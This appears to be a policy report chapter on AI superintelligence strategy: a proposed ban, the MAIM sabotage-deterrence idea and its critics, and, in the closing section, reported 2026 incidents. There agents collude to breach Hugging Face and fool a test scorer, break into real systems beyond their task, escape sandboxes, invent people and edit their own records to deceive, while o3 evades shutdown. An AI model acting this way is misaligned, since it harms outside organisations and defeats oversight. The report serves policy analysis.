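The bill's definition of superintelligence makes that objection more serious. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. Researchers have observed deception in current systems, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the bill might prohibit useful models that are nowhere near superintelligence. A narrower ban would give up less to China but be harder to enforce, because a developer could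 get close to the limit and then quickly exceed it.

President Trump rejects the idea of holding back. He told the United Nations that September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. If the lead is that large, the model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that the United States would lose less by delaying than China would. In public tests, however, the lead is only a few months, and a short lead makes Trump's worry about losing it more reasonable.

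Katzke and Futerman advised the administration to combine restraint with pressure. In a shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), they urged Trump to oppose any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad, and so force China to negotiate. The talks could lead to an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States could meanwhile keep competing in other kinds of AI. It would therefore give up less by holding back, but the article does not cover what Washington should do if the pressure fails.

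Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States do more safety research on its own, share the results and work with Chinese experts where it can, none of which requires China to stop. During the Cold War, American officials shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. Methods for controlling AI could spread in the same way, since no government wants to lose control of its system. Sharing them would make a Chinese superintelligence less likely to escape its makers, but would not protect Americans from one that stayed under Beijing's control, which is the outcome that advocates of racing fear most.

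## The case for deterring a rival's reckless project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a government set on building superintelligence first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every great power expected that, none would have much reason to try. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks can expect its victim to destroy it in return.

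They deny that they are calling for attacks on anyone's data centres. They think the standoff may soon exist anyway, because states already have the means and motive to disable each other's AI projects, and they want to keep it from turning into a war. Hendrycks and Schmidt are less detached in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they want the United States to issue clear warnings about rivals' destabilising projects.

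### How the threat would work

The main activity to deter is the complete handover of AI research to AI systems, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Human researchers who use AI as an assistant do not count. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. The standoff would work roughly as follows:

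1. Intelligence agencies watch rival laboratories and data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most laboratories is lax, and that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily.
2. Governments tell each other which activities they would treat as a threat to their survival, and keep talking as the technology changes.
3. If a rival carries on, the response starts with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It can rise to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.
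4. To keep the standoff stable, governments accept inspections, build large data centres away from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival suspects a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They describe it as pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

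### Why it does not require trust

A government that relies on MAIM does not have to believe a rival's promises, because it acts on its own intelligence and its interest in survival. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its makers kept control of it, so a government can act without first deciding how likely a loss of control is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats fear of a rival's advantage and fear of the rival's misaligned AI as separate motives for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that fear of a loss of control would give even a country's allies reason to object to a recursion.

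Fear of an accident may not be enough to stop a race without such a threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. A first strike costs *I* to attempt. It succeeds with probability *π* and wins a prize worth *V*, or it fails and brings destruction that costs *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

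If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120 to justify a first strike. If *D* doubles to 200, the prize has to be worth more than 220, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less tempting. In a race to AGI, a country that waits still faces the same risk of disaster because its rival goes ahead. The cost *D* counts equally against racing and waiting, so it drops out of the comparison. The prize then only has to be worth more than 20, however large *D* is.

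In the model, deterrence fails in such a race because the winner would leave nobody able to strike back. Under MAIM, rivals would impose the penalty earlier, while they can still act, and only on the country that races.

### Rivalry and restraint in one framework

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the trained parameters of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly through chip export controls. It would also help deterrence, because a few large projects are easier to watch and disable than many small ones. Competitiveness means building up American economic and military strength in AI. Under this strategy, the United States and China could compete as hard as they liked in chips, business and military technology, as long as neither alone began a recursion, in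 which AI does the research to build better AI.

Competitiveness is harder to reconcile with MAIM. MAIM requires both countries' projects to stay vulnerable, but a country that values its AI industry will want to protect it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI, possibly through economic sanctions, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. If that strategy deterred every kind of sabotage, China could no longer use the threat of sabotage to restrain an American project.

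In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think Washington might deliberately choose to fortify American AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without firm agreement on its rules. They also point out that MAIM would preserve the present balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up its chance of winning the AI race.

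### Seeing the danger in time

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but the start of a recursion might look like ordinary activity at a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide their training or spread it over many sites, and that even an open project might not show a rival how dangerous its system was. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also gain abilities after training, when engineers give it better tools. A foreign intelligence service would face the same uncertainties with much less information.

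Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see without inspections. To get inspections, the state might first have to threaten harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, which is closer to blackmail.

The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would move. Abecassis warns that it could move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Nobody has run a recursion, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

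Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem because a rival can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Amodei worried about AI gradually speeding up AI research, and that process offers no obvious moment to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both governments would recognise a national blackout as a grave event but might disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

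Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But drawing the line there would hold back all advanced AI, along with its benefits, so the proposal comes close to the prohibitions that opponents of a race want.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

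Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore the last good copy after an attack. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept going more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

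It would also be hard to stop a whole national effort with physical attacks. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, a case he had made in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile, and they think a powerful state could block them for months or years.

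A further difficulty, raised in the RAND commentary and quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged. Suppose, using invented figures, that winning is worth 100 and the project costs 5. If sabotage works nine times in ten, racing is still worth 5 on average (a tenth of 100, minus 5), while stopping is worth nothing. Sabotage alone would make racing worse than stopping only if it worked more than 95% of the time. At nine times in ten, an extra penalty of about 6 whenever sabotage succeeded would have the same effect, but imposing it would mean attacking something besides the AI project, which makes war more likely.

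Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might back down anyway if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods than a recursion.

### The risk of war

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If US officials knew this, they could ignore China's threats.

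Mazarr fears that governments would take the threats too seriously. Neither side could tell exactly when the other's project became dangerous, and a country that had already reached superintelligence could prevent its rival's strike. Both would therefore have reason to attack early, on poor evidence. He and his RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

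In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja play down the comparison with nuclear weapons, which they say they used mainly to teach the idea. The comparison can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that the differences can also be instructive, because they show which policies will not transfer. The important difference here is that MAIM relies on striking first.

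Hendrycks and Khoja mainly argue that these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Agreed steps of escalation would at least give everyone time to reconsider. They also see MAIM as a temporary measure that would have to hold for some years, until governments could rely more on inspections than on spying and sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests in its conclusion that countries might eventually carry out a slow recursion together, under joint supervision.

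This defence depends on a sudden leap in AI being likely enough to provoke an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on military stability. If they are right, countries that openly prepare to sabotage each other's data centres would create a danger of war that might not otherwise exist.

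Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its own data centres, which MAIM would keep exposed. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller published a related plan for riding out the arrival of AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington could reassure countries that fear an American superintelligence, for example by writing protections for national sovereignty into the rules that govern its models' behaviour. None of these measures would stop a rival determined to take the risk, which is the problem MAIM is meant to solve.

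### Deterring an accident

Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, but someone does choose to start a recursion, and a threat can change that choice. MAIM would penalise starting one, whether the government responsible wanted to dominate the world or sincerely believed its safeguards would hold. A government that trusts its engineers too much to fear an accident can still be deterred by the prospect of an attack on its data centres.

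*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence against only one form of loss of control, a recursion that escapes its developers. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets in the summer of 2026 were not running a recursion, so a threat against recursions would have given the company no reason to be more careful. Once an AI system has copied itself elsewhere, destroying the data centre where it began may achieve little. Mazarr expects loss-of-control incidents to be among the separate, accumulating dangers that strikes on a rival's AI industry cannot fix.

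The people taking the risk may also work for a company their government does not fully understand. An American threat against Beijing would restrain a laboratory in Hangzhou only if Chinese officials knew what the laboratory was doing and were willing to stop it. Abecassis suggests that governments may instead let their companies continue, for fear of ruining their only chance to win.

Sabotage could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "model poisoning", or secretly corrupting a model, as a possible form of attack. If the corruption damaged a model's safeguards but left its abilities intact, the developers could end up with a system harder to control than the one they meant to build. A laboratory that expected sabotage might also rush to finish, or keep quiet about a near-accident because a rival could take the news as a reason to attack.

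## The case against treating loss of control as a security threat

Supporters of an American lead, a prohibition and deterrence all think security officials should plan for a loss of control. Their critics disagree for different reasons. Some doubt the danger is real enough to plan around. Others would rather spend the money on countering terrorists, hackers and the Chinese military. Others expect any agreement to restrict only the United States. Some people who fear advanced AI think calling it a security threat makes it more dangerous.

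### Too speculative to guide policy

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most careful case against basing policy on imagined AI abilities, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. Fearon calls the problem "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

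No defence is enough against an AI system that is assumed to have whatever powers physics permits. If the system could hack a country's nuclear command network, the country could cut the network off from the outside world. But the system might still brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, and Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that. He writes that, on this assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get the technology first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

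Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because even a superintelligence would have limits. It could not predict the direction of an attack if the general in charge chose it by tossing a coin in private. It could not reliably estimate the chance of destroying every enemy submarine, bomber and mobile launcher at once, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse them. It would also need factories, and the cooperation of many people with conflicting aims, to turn a weapon design into a working force. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its weapons make it very hard to invade, and he expects that to remain true even if its enemies have AGI.

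The argument is strongest against people who expect AI to bring total military victory. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, distinguish this "dominance" view from the "extinction" view, which holds that people will probably lose control of superintelligence. Fearon disputes the dominance view because he thinks two of the five security problems that Mitre and Predd listed, wonder weapons and a sudden shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. He writes that he has no "considered views" on AI as an independent actor.

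Applying Fearon's essay to loss of control therefore means extending it, and the extension only partly works. An escaped system would face the same limits on prediction and would need factories too. But nuclear retaliation, the main reason for Fearon's confidence, would not deter a system with no cities to lose. Such a system could also do some harm without extraordinary powers, since existing models have copied themselves from server to server in experiments.

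Fearon's standard of proof is also meant for very costly or dangerous policies. A threat too uncertain to justify bombing a data centre may still justify testing models and keeping backup systems for the power grid. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, comes closer to a direct objection. He considers AI taking control of large military forces and starting wars by itself "unlikely and avoidable", at least in the near term.

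*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) goes much further and disputes the danger itself. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He argues that computers cannot make the commitments that human judgement depends on, because they do not care about anything. He also points out that AI companies, defence contractors and military buyers profit from frightening stories about AGI. He worries more about officers who trust AI too much, wars that leaders start because they expect AI to win them, and a financial crisis when the investment boom ends.

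His point about motives is fair, but a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. A misaligned system does not have to care about anything, or surpass people at everything, to act against its operators. The attacks by OpenAI agents on outside targets in the summer of 2026 weakened the claim that such behaviour is only a story. They did not show whether people could lose control permanently, because that depends on systems that nobody has built.

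### Misuse and the Chinese military are nearer dangers

Fearon does think AI could lead to a security disaster, but he expects people to cause it deliberately. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He also expects AI to help small groups spread distrust, which would make it harder for governments to deal with any threat, including AI.

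Remler considers the Chinese state the most important danger. He writes that Western researchers and regulators have focused on American developers, exaggerating the risks of technology built under the rule of law and giving Chinese companies "a free pass". He leaves uncontrolled AI behaviour mostly to other researchers. He calls some safety advocates' support for cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as a tool of state power.

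Remler cites procurement records showing that the Chinese military has adopted models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence work. A university that works closely with the military has filed patents for using DeepSeek's models to improve decision-making in drone swarms. A year earlier, Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that China's leading AI developers were all civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Both accounts can be true, because an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. But Remler adds that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse if the Communist Party asks for help.

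Misuse also has more known victims than loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025.

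Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, the department had published three, each weeks or months late. He also wants the Energy Department to run a classified programme that attacks Chinese models to find their weaknesses. These projects would probably need many of the same specialists who test American models for loss of control, so it matters which danger officials put first.

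This objection is about which danger should rank higher, and the best reply is that much of the work reduces both. Testing whether a model can break into a server shows what a hacker could do with it and what it could do if it escaped. Remler's advice to judge Chinese models by their abilities, rather than by how far they trail American ones, is equally useful against both dangers.

Some measures address only one of the two dangers, though. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help if it already ignores its operators, and making a model more obedient does not stop an army from using it. When the two dangers compete for money, how soon each might arrive is not enough to decide between them. A threat that is a tenth as likely deserves the same spending if it would do ten times the damage and money reduces it just as effectively. Research on controlling AI may also take years,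 so it has to start before the danger is close.

The events of 2026 did little to weaken the case for putting misuse first. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. That skill would make an escaped model more dangerous, but it would also help any government or criminal that obtained a similar model.

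### Agreements would bind only the United States

In a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg worry mainly that a treaty on AI would constrain the United States but not China. They argue that American companies would mostly comply because American law enforces treaties at home, while in China politics takes precedence over law and Beijing "intends to cheat". They say China has already done this with trade agreements, gaining access to foreign markets while using state power to avoid its own obligations. China is also behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up.

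They think inspections would be nearly impossible because the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email or helping to design a protein without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control as precedents. They would rather deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent, and develop American AI as quickly as possible.

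None of these precedents involves China violating an arms control agreement. Triolo writes that the United States has successfully negotiated with China on nuclear testing and proliferation. Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an AI agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage, but a government can want to avoid a disaster that would hurt both sides equally.

Dodge and Hochberg take the possibility of a loss-of-control disaster seriously. They describe a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told several models to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 got around the shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 without the instruction. They write that AI is developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of its own". But they also write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. That would help only if the better AI did what its operators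 wanted.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offers the best reply on inspections in the RAND and Perry World House volume. He agrees that nobody can tell from the outside what a data centre is doing, but argues that a chip can perform only so many calculations per second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can check how it used most of them, any secret project is limited to the rest. For example, if a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for how 950,000 were used, a hidden project could have no more than 50,000. A country that cheated could lose access to new chips, face tariffs or a trade embargo and, in extreme cases, risk military action.

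Brundage thinks this could work for frontier systems but not for the many smaller ones. Inspectors would first need an accurate count of chips, which is hard to get when China makes some of its own and smuggles in others. The 50,000 hidden chips in the example might also be enough to build a dangerous system once training methods improve. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, share some of Dodge and Hochberg's doubts. They argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones. That might reduce the risk of war, but a loss of control could begin in a civilian laboratory.

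Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also requires Washington to know where chips go, and they describe how badly it tracks them now. But an embargo still slows China somewhat if it has gaps, whereas gaps in a treaty could mean that only the United States slows down.

The objection treats loss of control of AI as a possible danger, but a lesser one than falling behind China. It applies mainly to treaties that limit AI development, and is much weaker against American safety testing or better defences at home, which don't depend on China keeping a promise. The events of 2026 did not affect the objection, because the incident channel agreed in September commits neither country to limit its AI. Testing whether China would cheat would require an agreement that goes much further, such as the US–China détente based on AI arms control that a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) argues for.

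### The language of security feeds the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely. But he disputes that the United States and China are already racing towards that point, and he fears that the belief could become self-fulfilling. "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", he writes in a passage quoted by one of his co-authors in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

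In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that Beijing mainly wanted to spread AI through its economy and had shown no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. They said the real race was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) also argue that there is no race with China, and that such a race would not be worth running.

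These critics think security language does harm at home and abroad. At home, they say, it makes safety rules look like surrender. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security language turns ordinary policy choices into "binary questions of national survival". Transformer reported that a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times.

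The same language weakens the position of people abroad who want caution. The Action Plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this language made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Triolo argues that secrecy could also lead to war. If the most advanced work is done in secret, other governments, including American allies, will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to AGI. A government that feared that a rival was close might attack a data centre or move against Taiwan. Triolo quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and notes that Amodei now wants to win that race. He recommends talking to Beijing about AGI, admitting Chinese companies to the industry's safety forum, and releasing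 model parameters openly. Open release would reduce secrecy but make a dangerous model impossible to recall.

This objection concerns the effects of calling loss of control a security threat. The best reply is that people who raise it mostly attack the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest. The shared-vulnerability argument does not depend on that claim, and it implies that an American accident would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues, for example, use the language of national security to argue against racing. Companies would also keep invoking China even if safety advocates stopped talking about security. Mark Zuckerberg invoked China in the Senate in 2018 when he argued against restrictions on facial recognition.

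But advocates cannot control what officials do with their warnings. The Gladstone report proposed a licensing plan for AI, for example, but a congressional commission soon called for a Manhattan Project for AI instead.

Events in 2026 supported some of the critics' claims more than others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* had called the security framing a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. But by that summer, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the same framing was also encouraging the government to review and license American AI. The two countries' agreement on an incident channel is also slight evidence against Triolo's prediction that American policy would keep blocking an international safety regime. The critics' central complaint remains valid, though. President Trump was still describing AI to the United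 Nations as a contest with a winner in the month they reached that agreement.

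## What recent incidents show

Much of the early evidence that AI systems act against their operators' wishes came from experiments that could not harm anyone outside the laboratory. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the model has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Testers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards to learn how dangerous the model could be without them.

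### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified flaw, alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

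Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them, and copied four private code repositories and some private data, according to OpenAI. They also misused accounts at other companies. One agent altered a private Hugging Face repository, but the change never reached the company's products.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the right flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents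 could have passed by handing in the flags.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and because they tended to help other agents. About 7% of their records also contained faked actions. These were small trials, and the stated aim was always to deceive the scorer, never a person.

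Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions, one of which it had asked them to add. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their account. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

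### Claude in two sets of tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three:

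- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
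- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, and broke into other organisations' systems.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also seemed to be luck, because it kept attacking in most of the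 reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide anything.

Mythos 5 tried to hide something in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave seven models a simulated network to break into and deliberately let them use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

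In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the exercise and became deceptive along the way, but could not tell when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's finding that Claude hid nothing applies only to Anthropic's own four cases, so it offers limited reassurance about the model.

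### Across borders, and in Chinese models

The clearest international case occurred in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed "public and non-public files" (iTnews, *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the attack may also have compromised three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

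In this incident, an American company's AI system had entered a foreign government's system, whereas American advocates of the shared-vulnerability argument usually worry about a Chinese laboratory's AI system reaching the United States.

There is less evidence about Chinese models. In August the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got out of a test environment. The firm had set the model a defensive exercise and accidentally left internet access open. Kimi K3 went online and fetched the answers but did not attack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

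The test used free software from AISI, but AISI took no part in it. According to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026), an AISI representative blamed how the firm had configured the software and said the firm had offered no evidence for its claims. AISI separately assessed the model's hacking ability with its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

A second Chinese case involves ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory linked to Alibaba. The agent left its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

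Chinese models also do things nobody asked them to do, but neither case involved a Chinese system breaking into an American organisation. That is only slightly reassuring, since Anthropic's incidents became known only because the company looked for them and published what it found, and a Chinese developer might do neither. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so Moonshot could not shut down every copy the way OpenAI shut down its research model.

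### How long it took to notice

The delay before the operators told the organisations affected ranged from days to more than half a year.

| Incident | Began | Operators told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or September |
| Anthropic's other three cases | April at the earliest | From July 27 |
| Medicare portal | June | September |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 |
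| AISI's test | July 25 | By August 4 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, after a separate alarm about activity on its own systems, and told the public a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI paused the tests, made repairs and resumed on July 7, but by the next day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated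 these failures as the main news in the company's report.

Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its first set of cases, and neither had noticed anything. Australian prime minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and text messages that show delays inside the Australian government too.

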